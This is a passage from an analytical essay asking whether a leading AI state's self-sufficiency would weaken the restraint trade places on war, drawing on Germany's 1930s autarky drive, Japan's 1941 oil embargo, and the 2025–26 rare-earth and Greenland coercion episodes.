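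A leading state that wanted concessions from the Netherlands would not need to capture ASML, so knowing that a captured factory would be useless would hardly deter it. The threat of a supply cut-off might deter it, but Pham and Scholten accept that this threat weakens as a country becomes self-sufficient. They say that if China could make its own advanced chips, it would lose less by invading Taiwan, and that if the United States could, it would have less reason to defend the island.

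Trade statistics can partly distinguish goods that are hard to replace, such as lenses, from goods that are easy to replace, such as steel. *International Power* measures one country's leverage over another by the imbalance in how much each imports from the other, giving more weight to goods whose buyers cannot easily switch suppliers. If a leading AI state learned to make a few such goods at home, it could lose much of its exposure on this measure while its total imports barely changed.

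### Unequal dependence and falling dependence

Evidence on unequal dependence is especially relevant because AI might let a leading state stop depending on its partners while they still relied on it. Morelli and Sonno first repeated the analysis by Martin and colleagues, using a dependence ratio of their own. Pairs of countries that relied more on each other had fewer disputes, and the effect again weakened with distance. Morelli and Sonno then examined neighbouring countries and the danger when only one of them has oil near the border.

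For the years since 1990, the researchers could also measure how much of each country's exports consisted of foreign inputs. They separated pairs of countries that relied on foreign inputs to a similar degree from pairs that did not. In the similar pairs, mutual trade dependence was associated with fewer disputes, and oil made no clear difference. In the unequal pairs, the effect of trade dependence was less than half as large and no longer statistically significant, while an oil imbalance greatly raised the risk of disputes.

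This offers at most tentative support for the lapse argument. Morelli and Sonno call the exercise preliminary, and the difference between their two estimates of the trade effect is only about 1.2 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Their measure also counts inputs from the whole world rather than from the other country in the pair. The evidence for a difference in the effect of oil is stronger. The result suggests that a tempting prize is more dangerous where economic positions are unequal, but it does not establish that inequality cancels the restraint from trade.

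Shifts in power between states resemble the AI case even more closely. In *Microchips and sneakers*, Zeng (2024) asks why relations between the United States and China became more tense even as their trade grew to 3.6 times its 1980 level in 1990 and more than a hundredfold by 2010. Zeng argues that trade also makes states stronger and that economic disruption is temporary, so a government may accept a few years of losses for a lasting political or territorial gain.

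Zeng used network analysis to measure how well each state could turn the gains from trade into military power. Trade in strategic goods promoted peace when the weaker state was relatively poor at this, but the effect could disappear as that state improved. The finding applies where the gap in power is not extreme, so it is more relevant to a China that is catching up than to a leader that is pulling far ahead. However, the reasoning about temporary losses applies to both cases, and it resembles Forethought's argument about an economy that doubles every year.

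None of these datasets includes a state whose need for its partners fell within a few years because machines took over research and production. Some do include falls in dependence, but war, sanctions or preparations for conflict often caused them, so the drop in trade was partly a sign of existing hostility. A leading AI state might stop importing because its automated factories had become cheaper, without any quarrel with its suppliers. Past estimates may exaggerate the risk of war in that case.

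They may also understate it. Replacing one supplier still left a country dependent on others for most of what it bought, and usually exposed to reprisals. Martin and colleagues also use a four-year lag to guard against reverse causation. If AI cut the time needed to replace suppliers to less than four years, their measure would still count a leading state as dependent after it had stopped being so.

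## Wars between trading partners: 1914, Germany's self-sufficiency drive and Japan's oil

From 1934 Germany's rulers set out to produce at home, or buy from neighbours they could dominate, the oil, rubber, ore and food that a hostile navy could cut off. Five years later they started a war. This is the closest precedent for the lapse argument, but it is imperfect because the programme only partly worked. Two other wars help in judging the argument. Britain and Germany fought in 1914 although they traded heavily, and Japan attacked the United States in 1941 after losing its main supply of oil.

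### Heavy trade and war in 1914

In the years before 1914, Britain was Germany's largest customer, and Germany was one of Britain's largest. Trade and lending had grown so fast that many people thought a great war had become impossible. *The Fourth Fighting Service* (2024), a history of early British economic statecraft, recounts that others wondered whether a government could use this interdependence as a weapon. As war approached, they made a serious but unguided attempt to work out how.

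Fear was part of their motive. Britain had given up self-sufficiency in food for free trade, and many people expected famine if a major war interrupted imports. Nicholas Mulder, a historian of sanctions, told Mahia Bashir in *The Rise of Sanctions as a Tool of Modern War* (2023) that a country that feels this vulnerable will naturally try to exploit the same weakness in others. Germany also imported food and raw materials, much of them by sea, past the Royal Navy.

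Trade gave Britain something to lose and a way of hurting Germany. If, as Copeland thinks, German leaders expected to be shut out of foreign markets anyway, the trade they had was less of a reason to avoid war. Many people in both countries also expected a short war, in which a few months of lost trade would hardly matter. Bankers in the City of London, who stood to lose a great deal, urged ministers to stay out of the war, but the bankers did not make the decision.

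Heavy trade is not enough to keep the peace. It may still have helped, since the powers that went to war in 1914 had settled crises over Morocco in 1906 and 1911 without fighting, though nobody can say how much the fear of losing trade contributed.

### The memory of the blockade

During the First World War, the Allied navies stopped ships bound for Germany, then limited imports by its neutral neighbours so that they had nothing spare to resell to it. Tocqueville 21's *Book Forum* (2022) reports Mulder's estimate that malnutrition made worse by the blockade killed 300,000 to 400,000 people in Germany. German officials at the time put the toll at 763,000, and much of the difference was propaganda. Air raids killed perhaps 2,000 civilians during the war.

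Historians disagree about whether hunger caused Germany's defeat. Mulder, who wrote *The Economic Weapon* (2022), thinks the blockade played only a supporting role. According to a CIA journal's review of the book, the German food supply improved between July and September 1918, and war production was higher than in any earlier year. The economic historian Paul Rhode, in another review, thinks Mulder is too optimistic about conditions in the blockaded countries.

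Beliefs about the blockade influenced the next war more than its effects did. German nationalists exaggerated its horrors to turn voters against the peace treaty. Supporters of the League of Nations exaggerated them to strengthen the peace settlement. The League could order its members to cut off all trade with an aggressor, but this threat would deter only governments that feared it.

German officers decided that Germany must never again depend on other countries for fuel, as Krammer (1978) describes in *Fueling the Third Reich*. In 1925 the army's supply staff worked out what a force of 63 divisions would need, concluded that Germany lacked the industry and fuel to support it, and planned for 16 divisions instead, according to Goralski and Freeburg's *Oil & War* (1987). Dependence on foreign fuel held back German military planning for a time, but it also gave the army a reason to seek self-sufficiency.

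### Schacht's New Plan

By 1934 Germany had almost run out of the gold and foreign currency it needed to pay for imports. The Depression had cut its export earnings, while rearmament was raising its demand for raw materials. That September Hjalmar Schacht, who ran both the central bank and the economics ministry, introduced the New Plan in response. Importers now had to get government permission before buying anything abroad, and officials favoured food and materials for rearmament.

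The plan also relied on bilateral clearing, a way of trading without gold or foreign currency. When a Berlin company bought Bulgarian tobacco, it paid marks into an account in Germany, and the Bulgarian central bank paid the growers in their own currency. Bulgaria could then spend the marks only on German goods. A country that sold a great deal to Germany therefore had to buy from Germany in return, or wait for its money. This gave Germany the hold over Bulgaria that Hirschman described.

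Clearing moved German trade towards countries that the Royal Navy could not easily cut off. South-eastern Europe's share of German imports rose from 7.5% in 1928 to 22% in 1938, according to the historian Richard Evans in *Autarky*. Imports from the rest of Europe fell from 7.25 billion marks to just under 3 billion over the same period. But the import cuts strained supplies of raw materials at home and soon held up rearmament, Evans adds.

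Schacht wanted to deal with the currency shortage by cutting other spending, including the expensive programme to make fuel from coal. The air force wanted the fuel, and in 1936 Hitler settled the dispute in its favour by making its commander, Hermann Göring, responsible for fuel supply.

### The Four-Year Plan

*Hitler's Confidential Memo on Autarky*, written in August 1936, became the basis of the Four-Year Plan. In it Hitler called for the army to be ready for deployment and the economy ready for war within four years. He wanted "100 per cent self-sufficiency" wherever feasible, regardless of cost. He argued that expensive tyres made in Germany were better than cheap foreign ones that the country lacked the currency to buy. Under Göring the plan came to cover labour, imports, wages, prices and raw materials, and Göring used the same powers to expropriate Germany's Jews.

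In Germany's drive for self-sufficiency, fuel came first. Germany had little oil but a great deal of coal, and both consist mainly of carbon and hydrogen. Petrol has far more hydrogen per carbon atom than coal, so turning coal into petrol mostly means adding hydrogen. Friedrich Bergius had found a way to do this directly, by heating a coal slurry with hydrogen and a catalyst to between 400 and 600°C at 200 to 700 times atmospheric pressure, then distilling the resulting liquid. Franz Fischer and Hans Tropsch had developed a gentler method. Steam broke the coal down into carbon monoxide and hydrogen, and a catalyst recombined the gases into synthetic crude oil at about 200°C and up to 20 atmospheres.

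The plan favoured the Bergius process because it produced aviation petrol, which the Fischer-Tropsch process did not. The chemical company IG Farben, which owned the rights to the Bergius process, also lobbied for it. By the end of the war Germany had twelve Bergius plants and nine Fischer-Tropsch plants, according to Stranges in *Germany's Synthetic Fuel Industry 1927-45*.

Producing synthetic fuel in Germany made no commercial sense. In August 1936 the largest plant was producing it at $8.93 a barrel, while American oil cost $4.75 delivered to Germany. The government guaranteed IG Farben a price and a market. That December it raised the duty on imported oil to about $13 a barrel, which made the synthetic fuel competitive.

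Rubber required more steps. Chemists made acetylene from coal and lime, converted it into butadiene gas, and linked the butadiene molecules into long chains, usually with styrene. They called the product Buna. German History in Documents and Images, an online archive, dates mass production to 1939. From 1941 IG Farben also tried to make Buna at Auschwitz, using prisoners as forced labour.

German iron ore was only about 26% iron, compared with about 45% for Swedish ore. Making a tonne of iron therefore took nearly four tonnes of German ore but little more than two tonnes of Swedish ore. Furnaces also had to be converted to use German ore. Hitler called both objections irrelevant. In March 1937 Göring told the steel companies to mine more of this unprofitable ore. According to German History in Documents and Images, they resisted, and he founded a state company to do it.

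Food was the hardest problem because Germany's farmland was limited. The government fixed prices, subsidised fertiliser and lent farmers money for machinery. Fat was especially scarce. In *Bauerntum im Kampf um Deutschlands Nahrungsfreiheit* (1939), the agriculture official Herbert Backe proposed closing the "fat gap" by growing more rapeseed, breeding protein-rich lupins for animal feed and hunting whales. Pursuing self-sufficiency in one product could make it harder to achieve in another. Since 1930 the government had required petrol companies to add alcohol made from potatoes, which saved a little oil. Hitler called for an end to this in his memorandum because the land was needed for food.

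### How far the programme got

The table compares Germany's position in different years with what Hitler and Göring wanted.

| Product | About 1933 | 1936 | Aim | 1938–39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil, from wells and from coal | Under 0.3 million tonnes from wells | 1.4 million tonnes | 4.3 million tonnes by 1940 | 3.1 million tonnes in 1939, with 63% of supply imported |
| Synthetic rubber | Almost none | A few thousand tonnes at most | 70,000–80,000 tonnes | 5,000 tonnes in 1938 |
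| Domestic iron ore | 2.5 million tonnes | 7 million tonnes | 20–30 million tonnes | Most ore still imported |
| Food | Not self-sufficient | About 80% home-grown | As much as possible | 80–83% home-grown |

The rubber and ore figures up to 1936 are Hitler's own, so they may be skewed in his government's favour. The later rubber figure, 96,000 tonnes for 1942, is from *Results of the Four Year Plan*, a teaching page on History Learning Site. The 1939 oil totals are from American wartime intelligence, reproduced in Panzerworld's *Yearly Production and Consumption*.

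Göring had promised complete independence in fuel within eighteen months. Shortages of steel, labour and private capital soon made that impossible. In July 1938 officials cut the target by 15%, and by 1940 output was still about 5% below the lower figure.

Even so, home production of oil more than doubled in three years, partly because Germany gained Austria's wells in 1938. But rearmament and new motorways increased demand by more, so imports rose too. Goralski and Freeburg put German consumption at about 90,000 barrels a day in 1936 and 150,000 in 1938. Converted to tonnes, that means imports rose from about 3 million tonnes a year to 5 million while the government was campaigning to do without them.

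Food self-sufficiency hardly changed. *Time* reported in 1937 that Germany imported 20% of its food and 45% of its fats, and *Supply in the Third Reich* puts home production at 80 to 83% in 1939. By then Germany was self-sufficient in bread, potatoes, sugar and meat, but German History in Documents and Images attributes this to strict rationing. Rationing can still shorten substitution time, and dictatorships find it easier to impose than democracies do.

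When the German army marched unopposed into Austria in March 1938, its tanks ran out of fuel 274 kilometres from Vienna. At the Nazi party rally that September, Hitler nevertheless announced that the economy could stand alone and that blockade was now "an entirely ineffective weapon".

### What Hitler said in private

Hitler had been more candid on 5 November 1937, when he met his foreign minister and the heads of the armed forces. They had asked for the meeting because a steel shortage was delaying rearmament, according to Wright and Stafford's *A Blueprint for World War?*. Hitler's adjutant, Hossbach, wrote up the discussion five days later in his *Summary of Hitler's Meeting with the Heads of the Armed Services* (1937), usually known as the Hossbach memorandum.

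Hitler judged that Germany could meet its own needs for coal, iron, light metals and edible fats, but not for copper or tin. It could make artificial textiles only as long as its timber lasted. He ruled out self-sufficiency in food because the soil was near its limit, the population was growing, and a bad harvest could require more foreign currency than Germany had.

Hitler then considered increasing trade but rejected it. He argued that treaties did not guarantee that the other side would carry them out, that former food exporters were building their own industries, and that German trade travelled along sea routes Britain dominated. He also thought that states that lived by foreign trade were militarily weak. The only remedy, he said, was more land in Europe. He expected that annexing Austria and Czechoslovakia would provide food for five or six million people, assuming he could force three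 million of the inhabitants to leave.

He also set a deadline of 1943–45, after which he expected that other countries would have caught up with German rearmament, German weapons would be out of date, and any year might bring a food crisis. He would act earlier if civil war or a war elsewhere paralysed France. Blomberg and Fritsch, who ran the war ministry and the army, objected that Germany must not have Britain and France as enemies.

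Historians have long debated whether the memorandum was a plan for war or one of Hitler's rambling monologues. It is good evidence of how he reasoned about trade, because he had no need to impress the public. He dismissed existing trade because he thought it would not last, which closely fits trade expectations theory.

### What Germany still had to buy

When war began in September 1939, even the most optimistic German estimates put the country's stocks at 5.2 months of motor fuel and 3.2 months of diesel. Britain blockaded Germany again, but Germany could now get supplies from the Soviet Union, because Hitler and Stalin had signed a non-aggression pact in August and trade agreements alongside it.

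Over the next 22 months the Soviet Union sent Germany roughly 900,000 tonnes of oil and more than 1.5 million tonnes of grain. It also sent manganese for steelmaking and phosphates for fertiliser, and let rubber from Asia cross its territory by rail. In return, Germany sent machinery and weapons, including an unfinished cruiser. The Soviet supplies closely matched the gaps that five years of self-sufficiency policy had left. The trade also gave Stalin a hold over Germany. He had used trade this way in March 1936, when German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland and Moscow stopped all its oil shipments to Germany, which then met about 12% of German needs.

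Germany ended the trade itself by invading the Soviet Union in June 1941. Its armed forces used about 354,000 tonnes of petrol and diesel that month, a rate at which all the oil the Soviets had delivered would have lasted about eleven weeks. The Caucasus oilfields were one of Hitler's main goals. The fields around Baku alone produced two and a half times as much oil as all of Axis Europe, but German troops never reached them. They captured the much smaller Maikop field but lost it before they could get much oil from it.

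### Whether self-sufficiency made war easier or its failure made war necessary

One explanation of these events is that partial self-sufficiency made aggression less risky. The military historian J. F. C. Fuller thought that Germany could not have declared war without synthetic fuel. About half of the petroleum Germany used from 1940 to 1944 was synthetic, and the air force relied especially on the Bergius plants. If Germany had depended on tankers for that fuel, a British blockade would have grounded its aircraft within months.

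The opposite explanation is that self-sufficiency failed, so Germany had to take what it could neither make nor safely buy. The Hossbach memorandum supports this, as does the army's conduct in Poland in 1939, when oil specialists in civilian clothes followed the tanks to restart the oilfields. Goralski and Freeburg write that the Red Army reached the richer fields first, leaving Germany with less than a third of Polish production.

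Hitler wanted conquest before the Four-Year Plan began, which counts against the claim that the failure of the self-sufficiency drive caused the wish for conquest. In his memorandum of August 1936, he wrote that the "final solution" to shortages was to extend Germany's living space, and that home production would only provide temporary relief until then.

Germany's shortages also resulted largely from its war plans. A peaceful Germany could have paid for imported grain and oil with exports, as West Germany did after 1945 with less land. Hitler could not rely on imports because he intended to fight the countries whose navies could block them. Krammer similarly argues that in 1941 the oil Germany and its allies produced would easily have met Germany's domestic needs if it had stopped attacking other countries.

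The failure seems to have influenced the timing. Hitler refused to wait beyond 1945 partly because he feared a food and currency crisis, and low fuel stocks gave his generals a reason to plan short campaigns. The two explanations are therefore more compatible than they first appear. Being cut off from trade still hurt Germany, but synthetic fuel and rationing let it survive long enough to seize supplies elsewhere. Romania became its ally in 1940 and provided about 3 million tonnes of oil products a year. In France and the Low Countries, the German army captured more than 7 million barrels of fuel in a few weeks.

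This bears on the lapse argument because an aggressor needs only enough self-sufficiency to last until it has replaced the lost supplies, and it can count on taking some of them by force. That was a realistic hope with oil and wheat, but it would be much less realistic with advanced chips, for the reasons given in the earlier discussion of a captured TSMC plant.

### Whether the threat of sanctions drove the search for self-sufficiency

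Mulder's *The Economic Weapon* adds another cause, the League of Nations' threat to isolate aggressors, which unintentionally encouraged autarky and helped push Germany, Italy and Japan to challenge the international order sooner. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, League members stopped lending to it and restricted trade, but not in oil. Mussolini later told Hitler that an oil embargo would have forced him to withdraw within a week. Germany's Four-Year Plan followed in 1936.

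Mulder describes a spiral in which fear of blockade made these governments want their own resources, and their attempts to seize them brought more sanctions, which made the need more urgent. Mulder borrows the historian Christopher Clark's phrase "temporal claustrophobia" for the feeling that time was running out. Harrison (2023), in a review of *The Economic Weapon*, summarises the effects as programmes to replace imported war materials, attacks on territories with food and fuel, and plans for quick victories. In Mulder's account, the desire for expansion came before the sanctions, which brought the war forward but did not cause it.

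In his 1936 memorandum, Hitler recalled that during the First World War Germany had owned large foreign assets but could not turn them into enough fuel, rubber, copper or tin. He did not mention the League of Nations or its sanctions on Italy. His immediate concerns were food, the shortage of foreign currency and the Soviet Union. The army had already supported synthetic fuel for a decade. The memory of the blockade therefore looks like a stronger cause of Germany's self-sufficiency drive than the League's threats, although the threats may have kept that memory alive.

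The economic historian Adam Tooze, a friend of Mulder's, stresses the change in the world economy. He writes in a newsletter on *The Economic Weapon* that in the 1920s the elites of Germany, Italy and Japan thought their interests lay with the West, and that the threat of sanctions did little harm. The same threat encouraged self-sufficiency and conquest only after the Depression. Tooze also points to ideology. In a speech in January 1939, Hitler connected Germany's shortage of hard currency with a coming world war and a threat to kill Europe's Jews, which a different government facing the same shortage would not have done.

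Harrison notes that the threat of sanctions did work against Yugoslavia, Turkey, Greece and Spain. These states gave way because they were small and had little hope of becoming self-sufficient. The three that defied the League were large enough to imagine becoming self-sufficient, and a leader in AI would be too.

### Japan's oil

Japan bought about four fifths of its oil from the United States. It had been at war in China since 1937, but American officials had hesitated to cut off the oil, partly because they feared that Japan would then seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. When Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, the United States froze Japan's assets, and within days the freeze amounted to a complete oil embargo. Britain and the Dutch joined it.

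Japan had enough oil in stock for two years at most, and less if its navy fought. It could not make up the shortfall by producing oil from coal. Its chemists had studied the process since the 1920s, but the government rushed to build large plants without first testing smaller ones, and production remained low. In December 1941 Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and began its advance on the East Indies.

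According to Responsible Statecraft's *Why great powers fight, and why they cooperate*, Copeland argues that Japan tried hard to keep the peace with the United States until the embargo left conquest as its only way to survive. Mulder claims only that economic pressure hastened a clash that was coming anyway. Mulder's claim is safer, because Japan had been expanding for a decade and could have ended the embargo by agreeing to leave Indochina and China.

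Fordham also doubts that the need to survive left Japan only one choice. In the roundtable by McAllister and colleagues, he points out that assassinations and other pressures had removed many of the Japanese politicians who might have compromised. The remaining leaders cared so much about Japan's status as a great power that they chose a war many of them expected to lose.

The embargo shows a weakness in trade as a restraint. While the oil was flowing, Japan risked losing it by attacking. Once the United States had cut it off, and would resume sales only on terms that Japan refused, the threat of losing it could no longer deter an attack. Japan also had less fuel every month, which made an early attack look better than a late one. *Desperate Measures* (2020), a study of economically isolated countries during wars, finds that they tend to choose riskier strategies and often widen the conflict,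 however much they had traded beforehand. For example, Germany decided in 1917 to sink merchant ships without warning, which brought the United States into the war against it.

A threat by trading partners to stop supplies may restrain a leading AI state more than actually stopping them would. The comparison with Japan is loose, because Japan could replace American oil quickly only by conquest, whereas a leader cut off from chips could keep using those already in its data centres while it built its own factories.

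### How a state that could replace its imports would differ

All of these cases ended in war, so they cannot show how often dependence leads to it. Spain, by contrast, stayed out of the Second World War. Franco owed his victory in the Spanish Civil War partly to German and Italian help, and Hitler wanted him to join the fighting in 1940, but Spain relied on oil and wheat that arrived by sea with British and American consent.

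The German government also had unusual racial aims that required land in eastern Europe whether or not Germany was short of food, so better trade or better chemistry might not have prevented the war. The case does not show that pursuing self-sufficiency makes an otherwise peaceful government aggressive.

A dominant AI state that could replace its imports would lack two of the motives in Hitler's argument. It would not need to seize foreign supplies, and no approaching shortage would set a deadline. Germany never overcame the competition between import replacement and military production. Each synthetic fuel plant used steel and workers that the armed forces wanted, and the fuel cost nearly twice as much as imported oil. If machines built the new factories, that competition might end. Size and wealth can have a similar effect. The United States quickly built a synthetic rubber industry after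 Japan captured its main source of natural rubber.

A self-sufficient AI state would be less restrained by its need for trade than Germany was. Blomberg and Fritsch could tell Hitler that a war with Britain and France was too dangerous, and Germany's thin stocks of fuel and food supported their case. Advisers to the leader of a self-sufficient state could not point to such shortages.

The years before that point look more like Germany's position in 1937. The leading state could manage without some imports for some months, but partners could still hurt it by withholding others. Unlike Germany, it could expect its position to improve with time. Hitler wanted to fight early because he thought Germany's advantage would disappear after 1943–45. A government that expected its factories to free it from foreign suppliers within a few years would have good reason to wait.

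## Recent cases of economic coercion, from rare earths to Greenland

Between April 2025 and January 2026, the United States twice backed away from economic penalties it had imposed or threatened. In the first case, China had restricted exports of rare earths, a group of 17 metals, and of magnets that contain them. In the second, European allies were resisting tariffs that President Trump had threatened in order to gain control of Greenland. The United States already led in AI, so these cases are the closest evidence of how the current leader treats partners it needs. By contrast, Russia's large energy trade did not prevent it from invading Ukraine in 2022.

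### China's controls of April 2025

Rare-earth magnets are used in cars, wind turbines, missiles and data centres. China mined about 60% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024, refined 91% of them and made 94% of the sintered magnets commonly used in cars and industrial motors, according to the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *With new export controls on critical minerals, supply concentration risks become reality* (2025).

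On 2 April 2025 Trump announced a 34% tariff on Chinese goods, and by 9 April he had raised it to 125%. China responded with its own tariffs. *Announcement No.18 of 2025*, issued by China's Ministry of Commerce on 4 April, also introduced a licence requirement for every export of seven rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The rule covered their alloys and compounds, and magnets containing samarium, terbium or dysprosium. The ministry cited national security and non-proliferation and did not mention the tariffs.

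China had not banned the exports, but approvals came slowly, and shipments fell sharply in April and May. Carmakers in the United States and Europe cut production, and some temporarily closed factories. Ford idled its Explorer plant in Chicago for a week in May. Argus Media's *Ford pauses production at Chicago plant* reported that a congressman blamed a shortage of minerals used in brakes, while Ford said only that it had brought forward a planned idle week. By June, Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, had acknowledged the shortage. "It's hand-to-mouth right now," he said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2025).

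A supplier of something very cheap can have a lot of power over a buyer who cannot do without it. The IEA calculated in 2026 that tripling the price of rare earths would raise the cost of making a car by only 0.1%. A carmaker can easily afford that, but if it cannot get the rare earths its motors need, it cannot sell the car at any price.

### Three truces

American and Chinese negotiators agreed three truces in 2025. The table gives the main terms.

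| Truce | China agreed to | The United States agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May | Cut its new tariffs to 10%; suspend or remove its other retaliation | Cut its new tariffs from 125% to 10% |
| London, June | Speed up rare-earth exports under its existing licensing system | Lift recent restrictions on chip-design software, ethane and jet engines |
| Busan, October | Suspend its October controls for a year; license exports of rare earths and four other minerals more freely; buy soybeans again | Cut tariffs by 10 percentage points; suspend a new export-control rule and port measures for a year |

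The Geneva terms, listed in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (2025), required China to lift the non-tariff measures it had taken since 2 April. American officials thought this included the rare-earth licensing requirements. China kept them, and the shortages continued.

In late May the US Commerce Department retaliated by restricting sales to China of chip-design software, jet engine parts, ethane and nuclear materials, and the government began revoking Chinese students' visas. The software was a chokepoint because Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens supplied 70% of the Chinese market, according to Liu in *US lifts chip design software curbs against China following London trade talks*. Ethane, a raw material for plastics, was a poor choice because almost half of American ethane exports had gone to China the year before. Tankers sat idle in American ports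 and American producers lost sales.

In London the two sides traded concessions on these measures. Transport Topics' *Export Controls Now on the Table in China Trade Talks* describes this as a major change in American policy. Washington had previously defended its technology controls on national security grounds and usually kept them out of trade talks, but now officials openly bargained with them to obtain magnets. Geoffrey Gertz, a former National Security Council official, warned that China and others would keep pushing for more. Farrell and Newman, in Foreign Affairs, date the true start of the age of weaponized interdependence to this agreement.

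The concession was narrower than this suggests. Washington gave up measures that were only weeks old, which it had apparently adopted as leverage, and it refused to discuss its ban on selling China the best AI chips. In July, The Star's *Trump pauses export controls to bolster China trade deal, FT says* (2025) carried a report, which Reuters could not verify, that the bureau in charge of export controls had been told to avoid tough action against China. If the report was accurate, the rare-earth shortage was discouraging new restrictions as well as leading Washington to drop recent ones.

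### The October controls

That autumn the Commerce Department announced that its export blacklist would also cover companies at least half owned by Chinese firms already on it, adding thousands of subsidiaries. On 9 October China announced much wider controls of its own.

Some of the October controls targeted the ways buyers were escaping the April ones. China added five more rare earths, including holmium. Since April, magnet makers had been redesigning their products to use holmium in place of the restricted metals. China also restricted exports of the equipment for milling, separating and refining rare earths, which other countries would need to build their own industry. The April controls imposed a loss on importers, while the October controls would also have lengthened their substitution time.

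China then claimed authority over goods made abroad. From 1 December, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) would have required foreign companies to get Chinese permission to export listed magnets, or parts containing them, if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. The United States had long applied a similar rule to semiconductors. China would have decided case by case on goods for making advanced chips or for AI research with potential military uses. It could therefore have slowed the American AI industry through suppliers in third countries.

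The IEA estimates that if China had fully enforced the October controls, $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China would have been at risk. That figure is the value of goods that depend on the metals. The actual loss would have been smaller because factories would have used up stocks and redesigned products.

The controls never took full effect. On 30 October Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, and each suspended his latest measures for a year. China postponed only the October restrictions, as Bruegel's *The Trump–Xi summit* (2025) pointed out, and the licensing rules for the first seven metals remained in force. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) therefore overstated the change when it described the new Chinese licences as the "de facto removal" of controls dating back to 2023. In May 2026, after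 a summit in Beijing, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) still listed shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium among the problems that China had promised to address.

When the one-year suspension expired in November 2026, China renewed it for only two months, until 10 January 2027. It can therefore threaten the same cut-off every few weeks without having to carry it out.

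### Why Washington compromised

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump and Xi Turn Back the Clock* argues that China's control of rare earths won Xi a tariff cut and the suspension of the subsidiaries rule without his giving up anything important, and that China learned that the best answer to American pressure is to hit back harder.

Other pressures also favored a settlement. A 125% tariff would have ended much of the trade between the two countries, and the United States bought $295 billion more goods from China in 2024 than it sold there. American importers and shoppers would have suffered regardless of the magnet supply. American farmers wanted a deal because China had stopped buying their soybeans. Trump wanted a meeting with Xi, and he presented the tariff cut at Busan as given in return for Chinese action against fentanyl ingredients. China also had reason to settle because it needed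 American software and customers.

The importance of these explanations differs from truce to truce. The Geneva truce would probably have happened without the rare-earth controls, because the tariffs were so damaging to both sides. The London truce is the strongest evidence that controlling a narrow input gives a country leverage, since negotiators explicitly traded software for magnets. The new controls, the soybeans and the approaching summit all contributed to the Busan truce, and nobody outside the two governments can tell how much each mattered.

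The shortage only partly restrained the United States. It stopped further escalation and made Washington withdraw some penalties, but the rest remained, and after Busan American tariffs on Chinese goods still stood at about 47%, by Trump's count. By November 2026 American courts had struck down the tariffs that rested on emergency powers, and Washington planned to replace them under another law, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026).

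### The Greenland tariffs

Greenland is a self-governing territory of Denmark, which belongs to both NATO and the European Union. On 5 January 2026 Trump said the United States "needs" the island for its security. At Denmark's request, eight European countries then sent a total of 36 soldiers there on a reconnaissance mission.

On 17 January Trump threatened eight European countries that had resisted his plans for Greenland, six of them EU members, with a new tariff of 10% from 1 February, rising to 25% on 1 June. Bruegel's *The end of the Turnberry truce* (2026) called the threat about as clear a case of economic coercion as one could find. The tariff would also have broken the trade agreement that the United States and the EU had reached at Turnberry, in Scotland, the summer before. The stronger party was thus threatening to break an agreement less than six months old over an unrelated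 dispute.

Trump dropped the threat at the World Economic Forum in Davos, days after making it and before the EU had imposed any countermeasures.

The EU already had a retaliatory package ready. In July 2025 it had approved extra tariffs of 10 to 30% on about €93 billion of American goods, then suspended them as part of the Turnberry deal, with the suspension due to end in early February. The package left out products for which Europe depended on the United States, and the only exports it restricted were steel and aluminium scrap. The European Parliament also held up the law that would have carried out the EU's side of the deal. These were ordinary trade measures that would have cost American exporters money but would not have forced American factories to close for lack of European parts.

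### The Anti-Coercion Instrument

The EU's stronger option was the Anti-Coercion Instrument, a 2023 law it has never used. The law applies when a foreign government uses or threatens trade or investment measures to influence a decision that belongs to the EU or one of its members. The EU can then respond by imposing tariffs, restricting exports or investment, or excluding foreign companies from government contracts.

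*Positioning the Anti-Coercion Instrument in the Greenland Crisis* (von Daniels, 2026) describes the procedure for using the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument. The European Commission, the EU's executive, first examines whether coercion has taken place, which may take up to four months. It then has up to ten weeks to draw up countermeasures. The member states approve them by a qualified majority, meaning at least 15 of the 27 countries, with at least 65% of the EU's population. If they don't, the Commission can submit a new proposal, which passes unless 15 countries oppose it. The Commission negotiates with the foreign government, and if the talks fail, it has up to six months to put the measures into effect.

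These stages can take more than a year in total. Von Daniels thought countermeasures could start within four to six months if the EU acted at once, but Trump's first tariff was due in fifteen days.

The instrument's voting rule is easier to meet than the unanimity that EU sanctions require, but governments still had reasons to hesitate. Several feared losing American support for a ceasefire in Ukraine, and others feared a split in NATO. Retaliation would also have hurt some countries more than others. Von Daniels considered German backing indispensable, and thought that broad sanctions on American companies might hurt Europe more than the United States. Bruegel replied that refusing to use the instrument would prove the EU could never answer coercion together. Both may be right, in which case the instrument was weak mainly because Europe depended on the United States for its defence.

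Since the law permits export restrictions, the EU could in principle have withheld ASML's chipmaking machines, Europe's closest equivalent to China's magnets. Think tanks published milder options. CSIS's *How Could Europe Respond to Future U.S. Threats to Greenland?* suggested tariffs on Kentucky bourbon, a ban on American takeovers of European companies and stricter enforcement of digital rules, and did not mention ASML. There were good reasons for caution, since an export ban would have cost one Dutch company, and the region around it, a large share of its business over a dispute about Danish territory. It would also have worked slowly, because chipmakers could keep using the machines they had. China's magnet controls stopped factories within weeks because carmakers use up magnets every day.

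### Why Trump withdrew the threat

Financial markets reacted faster than the EU. After Trump repeated that he wanted to own Greenland, American shares and the dollar fell, gold rose, and the US government had to pay more to borrow. A Deutsche Bank report pointed out that Europeans held about $8 trillion of American shares and bonds and could sell some of them. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, dismissed the idea as the work of a single analyst.

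On 20 January a Danish pension fund, AkademikerPension, announced that it would sell its $100 million of US government bonds, about one 80,000th of the US assets Europeans owned. A mass sale was unlikely, because most of these assets belong to private investors and funds, which governments cannot easily order to sell, and because heavy selling would have lowered the value of the sellers' remaining holdings. Prices fell without a mass sale, as thousands of investors became more cautious on their own, without a vote or a four-month inquiry. This fits the argument by Gartzke and colleagues that capital markets make threats expensive for the government that issues them.

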